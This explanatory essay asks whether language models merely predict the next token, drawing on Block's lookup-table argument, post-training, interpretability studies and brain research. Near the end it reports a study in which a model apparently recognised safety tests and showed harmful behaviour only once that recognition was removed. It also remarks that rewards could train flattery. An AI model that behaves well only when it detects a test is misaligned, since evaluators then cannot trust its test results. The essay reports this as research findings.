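Training on text prediction may also affect how models perform other tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the corresponding scores were 97 and 53 per cent.

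Common tasks were also easier than rare ones. GPT-4 was much better at a cipher that moves letters by 13 places than at one that moves them by 12, although neither is harder in principle. The 13-place cipher is over 100 times more common on the internet. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for such models, and that the models could do better with other prompts.

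These results fit the idea that a model relies on what usually appears in text when its calculation leaves the answer uncertain. They don't prove that next-token training is the only possible cause, since a person decoding a message by hand would also find it easier once the letters began to form a familiar sentence.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones have had much more post-training. A follow-up by the same researchers, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

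In o1-preview, the difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. The model scored 100 per cent when it made acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when it used the second letters, though it wrote far more reasoning for the second task. When sorting was made harder by using only words that began with "i", it again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces these effects but may not remove them. The model is two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to how large the effects are today.

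*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained small models from scratch on worked solutions to shortest-route problems, some efficient and others with unnecessary steps. The paper concludes from how confidently the models predicted the next token that they were biased towards learning the inefficient solutions. Text that is easy to predict one step at a time isn't necessarily the best solution to a problem.

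### After post-training, what is the model predicting?

In the text-prediction stage, a next-token probability estimates how often a text continues with that token. Suppose that, among texts that name the capital of Australia, 70 per cent correctly give "Canberra" and 30 per cent give "Sydney". The loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a good predictor repeats the common mistake in three answers out of ten.

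Now suppose we reward the model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it says "Canberra" with probability q, its average reward is q, which is highest when q is 1. But 0.7 is a better estimate of how often people write "Canberra". This training makes the model worse at predicting the text because it rewards correct answers instead of accurate predictions.

OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train the o1 models for complex reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes a small-scale example. The researchers first trained models on worked solutions for 3,000 steps, which left accuracy well below 100 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

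They also included a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. With such a penalty, the ideal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the Australian example, β = 1 would raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.7 to about 0.86. The researchers used β = 0.03, which would raise it to practically 1.

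This ideal result is an energy-based model, so next-token probabilities can represent it exactly, whatever the rewards are. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* connects energy-based models, next-token models and post-training in this way.

The model could still be described as predicting, but now it predicts what people would write if they were always right. That description fits this example well, because a very small β leaves only the correct answers, in their old proportions. But nobody has a collection of such texts for the model to match, and the reward determines what they would contain. If the engineers rewarded flattery instead, the model would "predict" what people would write if they always flattered the reader. In that sense, any behaviour that someone rewards could count as a prediction.

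The word "prediction" still correctly describes the first stage of training and the form of the output. After training on rewards, though, a probability of 0.9 for the next token means that the model will choose that token nine times out of ten in that position, which need not match how often any writer would choose it.

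## If the outputs match, does it matter what happens inside?

Suppose we write one of Nadia's mornings on each of ten cards: "coffee, walk" on four, "coffee, bus" on two, "tea, walk" on one and "tea, bus" on three. We draw a card at random and write down the drink. Then we set aside the cards with the other drink, draw again from the rest, and write down the journey. This reproduces her next-step distributions exactly, but nobody would say the cards are deciding how to get to work.

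The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that does much the same for whole conversations. He used it to argue that a system could say everything an intelligent person would say without being intelligent.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Alan Turing had proposed a test in 1950 in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stricter definition that doesn't rely on a judge, in which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly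 to anything anyone might type. By "intelligent" he meant able to think or reason at all, rather than clever.

His machine meets this definition. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and picks again.

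This is the procedure with the cards. If the programmers listed each conversation as often as its probability required, the machine would be the kind of sampler that the equivalence describes, with whole sentences as its tokens. It would also have the same policy as Aunt Bertha, since the list covers everything anyone could type to her within the hour. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

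Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. It doesn't require every thinker to work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, we shouldn't stop calling them intelligent on learning that their minds process information differently. Block claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent, including looking up a stored reply.

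### Could the table exist?

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

He mentions ways to reduce the number of branches. The programmers could store a single reply to each remark, so that only the other person's sentences add branches, but 50 of those sentences still produce 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches. They could also restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, but this doesn't help enough either. Yudkowsky (2008) calculates in *GAZP vs. GLUT* that a table of all exchanges of twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

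Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be conceivable. Some people define intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly, and a definition fails if we can describe one clear exception. He compares this definition to a definition of life that accidentally includes paper clips. We could reject that definition without having a better one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a repair: define intelligence as responding sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside, and that seems right. But the repair is also useful for thinking about real systems, because their resources are limited. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, put the size of language models at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² parameters. A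 system of that size can't contain 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so if it replied sensibly to whatever people typed, it couldn't be doing so by looking up whole conversations.

A sceptic can make the weaker claim that a model mixes stored text with simple tricks. Block himself imagines a smaller machine that combines some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and that does only as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads things. Millière and Buckner take this sort of worry seriously, because networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn, and a large model's training text contains the answers to many exam questions. They suggest starting from the hypothesis that a model is only looking things up and asking what evidence would refute it. They think the evidence does refute it, because the models also combine patterns into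 new text.

Altering a familiar question can reveal that a system is looking up its answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, apparently because they had matched the question to a stored answer. People do this too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Such a failure is good evidence of how a system handled that question, but it gives little reason to think that the system handles every question that way.

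### Did its makers do the thinking?

Block attributes the intelligence in the table's replies to the people who thought of them, rather than to the machine. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers can say "Jones thought of that pun" and be literally right. Block also describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play, because the grandmasters chose the moves.

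Block argues that if engineers build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its answers are its own, just as our thoughts are our own although our parents had a lot to do with producing us. The table is different because its makers stored the exact sentences it types. His argument about the table therefore doesn't imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its designers.

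In a related argument about consciousness, Yudkowsky asks how anyone would obtain a lookup table that matches a human brain's inputs and outputs, since nearly all possible tables would produce gibberish. The natural way is to simulate the brain and record its responses. The table's output would then include talk of an inner life because a conscious process produced those responses. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which can also emit talk about consciousness while somebody else does the thinking. If someone instead drew the right table from a bin of random ones, he asks how they recognised it, and suspects that whatever recognised it was conscious.

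But if the draw really was pure luck, *GAZP vs. GLUT* grants that the table wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. One commenter was still willing to call the table conscious. Block similarly says in a footnote that a machine formed by cosmic accident would be as unintelligent as the same machine built by programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary.

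So the table isn't a thinker just because there is a thinker somewhere in its history, and it wouldn't become one if it had no history. A language model falls between these two cases. It learned from text that people wrote, and nearly everything it can say depends on that text. But when it produces a sentence that nobody had written, we can't point to a person who thought of it. Whether the sentence reflects any thinking by the model then depends on how the model put it together.

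### The same probabilities by another route

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a way of keeping such questions apart in his book *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels at which we can describe anything that processes information:

- **Computational:** what the system works out, and why that is the right thing to work out.
- **Algorithmic:** how it represents the information, and the steps it takes.
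- **Implementational:** the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices, and addition is appropriate partly because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which we hand over our shopping. It might represent the prices in decimal or binary, and use gears or transistors. The equivalence gives us part of the computational level, namely which outputs follow which histories and how often. It leaves out why those outputs are appropriate, as well as both of the other levels.

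Language-model software offers an everyday example of two algorithms with the same output distribution. In speculative decoding, which Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google described in 2022, a small, fast model drafts several tokens. The large model then computes its own probability for each drafted token in a single pass. The software accepts a token if the large model gives it at least as much probability as the small model did. Otherwise, it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the small model's. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave more probability than the small one did, with chances proportional to the difference.

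Take the earlier history "The train to Leeds was", and treat "anything else" as a single token.

| next token | small model | large model | accepted from draft | added as replacement | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| delayed | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| cancelled | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

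The small model drafts "late" too often, so the software accepts it only five times out of seven, and 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The rejected drafts account for the other 0.2, which equals the total by which the small model's probabilities for the other tokens were too low. Accepted drafts always give each token the smaller of its two probabilities, and the replacements add whatever is needed to reach the large model's probability.

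The method saves time because the large model can check several tokens in one pass. In this example, a drafted token is kept with probability 0.8. If that held at every position and the small model drafted four tokens per pass, each pass of the large model would produce an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens, instead of one. Leviathan and his co-authors reported that the method made one of Google's models run two to three times faster.

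You could not tell which procedure had produced a text, however much you read. The procedures still differ in speed and in how they respond to damage. If someone replaced the small model with a terrible one, the text would have the same distribution but take longer to produce. This is a mild example of different processes giving the same outputs, because the large model works out its probabilities by the same internal steps either way. Block's table is the extreme example, since it would keep the distribution without any of those steps.

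### A complaint about where the words come from

Some critics of language models can accept everything so far. In the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", Bender and her co-authors objected to how the models came to produce text. When a person writes something coherent, we reasonably assume that they understand it, because they learned the language by talking to people, which meant having something to say and working out what the listener already knew and wanted. A language model learned by predicting text, and Bender and her co-authors point out that its "training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They infer that there is no intention behind its sentences, and no model of the world or of the reader, and that readers supply the meaning themselves.

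*Deflating Deflationism* compares this to Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls over sand and happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. However good the likeness, the ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him and didn't mean to draw anything. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two islands and studies the messages until it can impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to make from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

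The critics claim that Nadia's sentence has a source that the model's identical sentence lacks. She writes "the bus was late" because she stood at the stop for twenty minutes and wants her boss to forgive her. Block's machine shows that identical sentences can have very different sources. Replying that people also have next-step probabilities doesn't answer this claim, because the critics can agree that an observer could attach a probability to each of Nadia's words.

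The critics' argument needs one more step, however. Block's accidental machine fails because its processing is too simple, not because of its peculiar origin. If he is right, a system's history is only a clue to what goes on inside it. The critics must therefore hold either that nothing can understand language without having learned it from conversation, or that predicting text is very unlikely to produce a model of the world or the reader. The first claim is a disputed philosophical one, while the second is partly empirical and can be investigated by examining what happens inside these systems.

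### The fallacy of redescription

Many critics argue more simply that a language model can't be reasoning because all it does is statistics, linear algebra, or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call this the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, and a brain couldn't produce thought because it is only neurons firing. For the argument to work, a critic would have to show that no system fitting that description could carry out the processes reasoning requires, however its parts were organised.

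This shows that the word "just" is unwarranted, but not that a model has any further abilities. Millière and Buckner argue that facts about a model's design, size, objective and training data often can't settle what it can do, so we need experiments on what it learned. Bender and her co-authors don't commit the fallacy, because they argue from the model's history and not merely from the fact that it can be described in dull terms.

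In the paper that compared language models with Play-Doh, Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar argument against people who describe a model only as a "next-token predictor". At a lower level, the model can be described as only multiplying numbers, with no mention of words. People who find that description too low-level usually say that training shaped the numbers to predict tokens. But later training shaped the predictions to answer questions, so by the same standard we should go up another level and describe the model as answering questions. This is a good argument against anyone who uses design history to pick the correct level, but it doesn't affect someone who thinks every level is equally correct.

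They also argue that the low-level description explains too little. Suppose one model gives good answers about baseball and another gives good advice about baking. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first gives bad advice about baking. They compare the description to the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which natural selection acts only on genes. Genes do the copying, but a biologist can't explain why some spread without mentioning the organisms that live or die. Similarly, the model assembles tokens, but to explain a good answer we have to mention the relations among many tokens that it has learned to track. A critic could grant all of this and still say that tracking relations among tokens falls short of thinking, but the argument does show that "it predicts the next token" is only the start of an explanation of a particular answer.

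### When does one explanation replace another?

*Deflating Deflationism* states two conditions an explanation must meet before it makes talk of mental states unnecessary. It must compete with the mental explanation, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and it must be the better explanation.

The usual candidates don't clearly meet the requirement to compete. We can explain why Nadia took the tram by saying that she wanted to arrive dry, or by describing what her neurons did, and most people accept both explanations. So a critic who says that next-token prediction rules out beliefs in a model must either accept that neurons rule out beliefs in Nadia or explain why the two cases differ. Facts about training don't obviously compete either, because predicting the next token includes many tasks, some of which call for reasoning. A model could complete "All men are mortal, Socrates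 is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning or by remembering a famous example, and the training objective is compatible with both.

Where two explanations do compete, critics usually prefer theirs because it is simpler. Grzankowski, Keeling and their co-authors reply that simplicity decides the matter only when the explanations are otherwise equal. In a test that psychologists give to young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must say where Sally will look when she comes back. If we explain a model's answer of "in the basket" by saying that it can represent what other people believe, we can predict that it will also handle stories with other characters and hiding places. If we say only that the model predicted the next token, we can't predict anything about those stories, because the same description would fit a wrong answer equally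 well. If we say that the model is matching superficial patterns, we can predict that small changes will confuse it, but this is a claim about mechanism that goes well beyond next-token prediction.

The paper concedes that when a model says it feels pain, its training on countless human descriptions of pain plausibly explains the words completely, and that this explanation competes with the suggestion that the model is really in pain. The reason for treating this case differently from arithmetic seems sound. The answer to a new arithmetic problem isn't in any text, so something has to work it out. But a system can produce convincing sentences about pain by knowing how people talk about it, without feeling anything. A model's claim to feel pain is therefore very weak evidence that it does, though this doesn't prove that models feel nothing.

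*Deflating Deflationism* makes two replies to the argument from history. First, researchers don't know enough about minds to say with confidence which histories understanding requires. Second, it isn't clear that the models lack any representation of the reader. Post-training rewards answers that people like, and a model that could represent what people want would do better in that training. Bender and her co-authors wrote in 2021, before this kind of training became standard for chatbots. But the fact that such a representation would help doesn't show that the models developed one.

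### What researchers have found inside

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked for planning in poetry written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's internal calculations with a second network built from "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. When they asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added a "green" feature, it wrote one ending in "green".

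By changing the features, the researchers showed that the intended rhyme helped determine the words leading up to it. Observing the features would have shown only a correlation. The result refutes the claim that a system that emits one token at a time can't be aiming at a later one. The couplet alone couldn't have shown this, because Block's machine could print the same two lines. The evidence is limited, because the second network only approximates the model and the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

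The same study examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another identified the last digit as 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model generated an account of carrying the one, the method taught in school. The sum was correct, but the account described a different algorithm, in Marr's sense, from the one the model had used. So we can't discover the algorithm by asking the model for it, although people are often unreliable about their own methods too.

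Anthropic's study of line breaks, which Alexander cited for the strange curves it found, examines a simpler task. The model receives tokens instead of letters, so to predict where a line of fixed width will end, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. The researchers could disrupt this count by inserting the symbols "@@", which mark locations in some computer files. A model that had merely memorised which words end lines would have no count to disrupt. But a character count is a very modest model of the world, and plenty of ordinary software keeps one.

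In the most ambitious of these studies, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for things that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ready to mention, whether or not it did. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. The researchers measured how a small change to those numbers would affect the model's output at that token and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This let them convert the numbers at any layer into a ranked list of words that those numbers would, on average, make the model more likely to say. The averaging separates a general readiness to mention something from what the model was about to say in a particular context. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the representations it picks out the J-space.

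The words on these lists are often neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the reply. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it wrote an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. They also swapped one concept for another. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe what happened when the model was reading a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French":

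| task | before the swap | after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |

The model thus used one internal representation to answer several different questions, which is hard to explain if each answer was stored separately. The last row shows that the model could keep writing Spanish without the representation it used to name the language it was reading. More generally, when the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The character count for line breaks normally stays outside the J-space and enters it only when a task requires the model to use the count explicitly. So "it's just predicting the next token" may describe some of the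 model's internal work much better than the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method has weaknesses. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. They were also studying their own company's model. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model anyone can download.

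The results challenge one part of the argument from history. If a model represents which language a passage is in, and can apply that to greetings and currencies, then learning from text did not prevent it from representing facts about the world. The study also found that reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the J-space while the post-trained model was still reading the user's message, but not in the version trained only to predict text. That is some evidence that post-training leads a model to register the person it is answering. It is harder to say whether the model ever means anything by its reply. A list of words from the middle layers won't persuade a philosopher who thinks that intentions require needs, a body or a life among other speakers.

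Whether the model is conscious remains open for a different reason. The study takes its main comparison from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Even a perfect match would settle the question only for people who already accept the theory. *J-Space* (2026) notes that some headlines claimed Anthropic had found consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues were investigating whether information is available for report and reasoning, and they take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the theory, call the work a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The model largely lacks activity that sustains itself in loops, and it has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

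What happens inside can also matter to someone who only wants to predict what a system will do next. Gurnee and colleagues found that during safety tests the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected the test. When they removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had not shown before. Two models could therefore give identical answers throughout a test, one because it behaves that way everywhere and the other because it has detected the test, and then give different answers once the test is over.

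## Do human brains in fact predict words or draw samples?

The equivalence doesn't depend on how brains work, so no brain scan could refute it. But many people who reply "so do you" mean something more specific that could be false. They may mean that the brain works by predicting its next input, or that people decide by drawing samples from a distribution in their heads. They may also assume that people are good at predicting the next word, or that a single trained model could forecast what anyone will choose. Researchers have tested all of these claims, with mixed results.

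### Does the brain predict upcoming words?

Scott Alexander's comparison relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Neuroscientists developed the theory to explain vision and later extended it to language.

Much of the older evidence comes from the brain's response after a word arrives. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400 about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is stronger when the word is unexpected. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review from July 2026, reports that a word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability in context) reliably predicts this response. *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm* (Chiu, Hubbard and Federmeier, 2026) mentions a separate signal that appears when a word violates a prediction.

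However, an unexpected word may be harder to fit into the sentence whether or not the brain predicted a different one. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* treats the N400 mainly as a sign of this fitting process. An experiment by Ito and colleagues, which *In the Words of Others* describes, partly avoids the problem. Participants read sentences that ended with a predictable word, such as "book", or an unpredictable one, such as "hook" or "sofa". The N400 was smaller for words like "hook" than for words like "sofa", although "hook" makes no more sense in the sentence. This suggests that participants already expected something that looked or sounded like "book". But the effect appeared only when the ending was highly predictable and the words came one every 700 milliseconds, which is much slower than ordinary speech. The experiment therefore doesn't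 show that the brain predicts every word.

A more direct test is to look for signs of a word in a listener's brain before the word is spoken. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity through electrodes implanted in nine people with epilepsy, who listened to a 30-minute podcast with no instruction to predict. The researchers represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, with similar lists for related words. They fitted a formula that used these numbers to estimate the activity at each electrode, and tested it on activity from earlier and earlier moments. Its estimates were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began.

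Goldstein and colleagues also looked at words that GPT-2 had guessed wrongly. After "our story begins deep in the", GPT-2's top guess was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". Before such words began, brain activity matched the wrong guess, and afterwards it matched the word that people heard. They concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word, although they accept that the internal mechanisms differ.

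Earlier research found that the better a language model predicts the next word, the better its internal numbers match brain activity. It doesn't follow that brains and models have the same objective, though some researchers took the finding as evidence that they do. Antonello and Huth (2024) showed why in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They compared 97 sets of internal numbers from language models, translation programs and other language software with brain scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories. A set's fit to the scans had a correlation of 0.847 with how well it predicted the next word, where 1 would be perfect.

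But the fit also had a correlation of 0.864 with how useful a set was for reconstructing the other sets in general, and of 0.780 with how useful it was for reconstructing the internal numbers of an English-to-German translation program. None of the five people spoke fluent German, so their brains were presumably not translating the stories into it. More likely, numbers that capture a lot about language are useful for all of these tasks.

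Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of a small version of GPT-2. The twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched the brain better. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth did not explain significantly more activity anywhere in the cortex. They regard these results as a reason not to count the match between models and brains in favour of predictive coding, but they don't regard them as evidence against it.

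The correlation seems solid. *Open reviews* (2025), by one of Goldstein's co-authors, defends it against a failed replication by citing a study that used two kinds of recording, with about 100 people in each, and notes that Antonello and Huth found it too. The dispute is over what the correlation means. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' main, general features, not their quirks, predict brain responses. This fits Antonello and Huth's explanation but doesn't rule out prediction, since general features may be what a system learns by predicting.

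Evidence from brain activity recorded before a word begins has a similar problem. Suppose a story often contains the name "Sherlock Holmes". Because the word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", a formula that takes the numbers representing "Holmes" as input can estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock". The estimate then matches brain activity from before "Holmes" was spoken, even if the brain was responding only to the word it had just heard.

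Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026). They first reproduced Goldstein's results in magnetic recordings of three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The formula worked before a word began, and worked better when the word was predictable. Then they replaced the brain activity with the sound of the stories. The same two effects appeared, even though a sound recording can't predict anything. The effects also appeared when the researchers replaced the brain activity with fixed lists of numbers for the words, and when they used Goldstein's podcast.

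Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation, for example by leaving out pairs of words that occurred more than once. Schönmann and colleagues did the same, but the sound before a word still seemed to contain signs of that word. A stronger correction removed from each word's numbers everything a linear formula could predict from the previous word's numbers, but this didn't solve the problem either.

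The same explanation could also apply to the "ocean" result, even though nobody said "ocean", because GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words and so the guess carries information about them. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) also concludes that activity before a word begins doesn't show that the brain has activated the word early. The same doubt applies to *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), in which Caucheteux, Gramfort and King analysed brain scans of 304 people and found that adding information about later words improved a model's match with brain activity.

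Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that the brain predicts. Reading times and brain responses vary with even small differences in how predictable a word is. They suggest that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if it reveals more about the coming word than the preceding speech does. Their magnetic recordings didn't meet this standard, but less noisy recordings from implanted electrodes might. If those failed too, we would have good reason to doubt that the brain constantly activates words in advance. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls for experiments that test causes instead of correlations.

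The general theory is harder to refute than the claim about words. A supporter can say that the brain predicts abstract ideas instead of particular words, or that prediction is only how it learned language. Antonello and Huth find both versions plausible but say it is unclear what evidence could refute them.

Even if the brain predicts each word, it does so when listening or reading, whereas a chatbot samples to produce its own words. Some researchers think listeners predict by silently imitating the speaker, using the same mechanisms they use to talk. That would link understanding and speaking more closely, but it wouldn't show that people choose their own words by drawing from a distribution.

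### Do people decide by drawing samples?

Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and everything she knows supports a 70 per cent chance of rain. If carrying it for nothing is as annoying as getting wet, she should take it. But instead of working out the chance of rain, she might imagine one possible afternoon and take the umbrella if it rains in the one she imagines. According to the sampling hypothesis, people make many decisions in roughly this way.

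| how she decides | takes the umbrella | makes the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| imagines one afternoon | 70% | 58% |
| follows the majority of three imagined afternoons | 78% | 61% |
| works out that rain is more likely | 100% | 70% |

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) note that people often seem to decide from just one or a few samples. They argue that this can be sensible because sampling takes time. Suppose Nadia faces many yes-or-no decisions, and the probability that "yes" is right is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. One sample gives the right answer 67 per cent of the time, three samples 70 per cent, and a perfect calculation 75 per cent. If each sample takes a second and acting on the decision takes ten, in 1,430 seconds she can make 130 decisions with one sample each and get about 87 right. With three samples each, she can make only 110 and get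 about 77 right.

This calculation shows that sampling can be a good strategy, not that people use it. Vul and Harold Pashler had tested one consequence of the idea in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either straight away or three weeks later. If people's first guesses had already used everything they knew, the second guesses should have added nothing useful. But the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and a delayed one helped about a third as much.

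We would expect these results if people used only part of what they know for each guess. But the results don't establish that the brain contains a distribution and draws from it at random. Someone who thinks of a large airport in Texas today and a small one in Alaska next month will also give two different answers, each with some useful information.

In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater use sampling to explain why people can handle uncertainty well in everyday life but make basic mistakes when asked about probabilities. They propose that the brain draws samples without representing or calculating probabilities. Its judgements would obey the laws of probability if it could draw unlimited samples, but drawing only a few leads to systematic errors. For example, people sometimes judge that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. If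 someone asks Nadia about "rain and strong wind", she may start by imagining a storm, then think of similar afternoons and overestimate how common storms are.

If Sanborn and Chater are right, people and language models are similar in that both use random draws. An important difference is that, on their theory, the brain has no list of probabilities like the one a language model computes. Another difference is that Nadia samples possible afternoons and then chooses what to do, whereas a language model samples the next token directly.

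People's choices could vary for reasons other than sampling. Nadia might always choose what seems best at the time, but worry more about rain on some days than on others. She might vary her choices because she is looking for a pattern or still learning. Each of these explanations could account for her taking the umbrella on 70 per cent of similar mornings.

The small sample may instead come from the outside world. If a gamble pays a large prize 5 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of people who try it ten times will never see the prize. They may then ignore the prize when they choose, even if they make perfect use of everything they have seen.

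Averages over many people can also be misleading. A 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that people's predictions about everyday quantities, such as how long someone will live, were close to the best possible. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that these predictions were averages over many people, and proposed a simpler account in which each person knows only a sample of cases. If a thousand people each knew one person's age at death and gave it as their answer, the spread of their answers would closely match the distribution of lifespans, although none of them would know that distribution.

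A good test of the sampling hypothesis would vary how long people have to decide. If extra time allows more samples, Nadia should take the umbrella on more than 70 per cent of such mornings, and with enough time on nearly all of them. It would count against the hypothesis if extra time never made choices more consistent, or if how often people chose an option was unrelated to how likely they thought it was to be right.

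Supporters of the sampling hypothesis can also change which samples they think people draw. Rare but extreme events, such as car crashes, affect people's decisions more than ordinary events do, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that this may be a rational use of limited time. The idea is reasonable, but if we adjust the samples to fit each new bias, the hypothesis will soon fit any choice that people make. To test it, we need to decide which events people will oversample before we look at what they do.

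### How good are people at guessing the next word?

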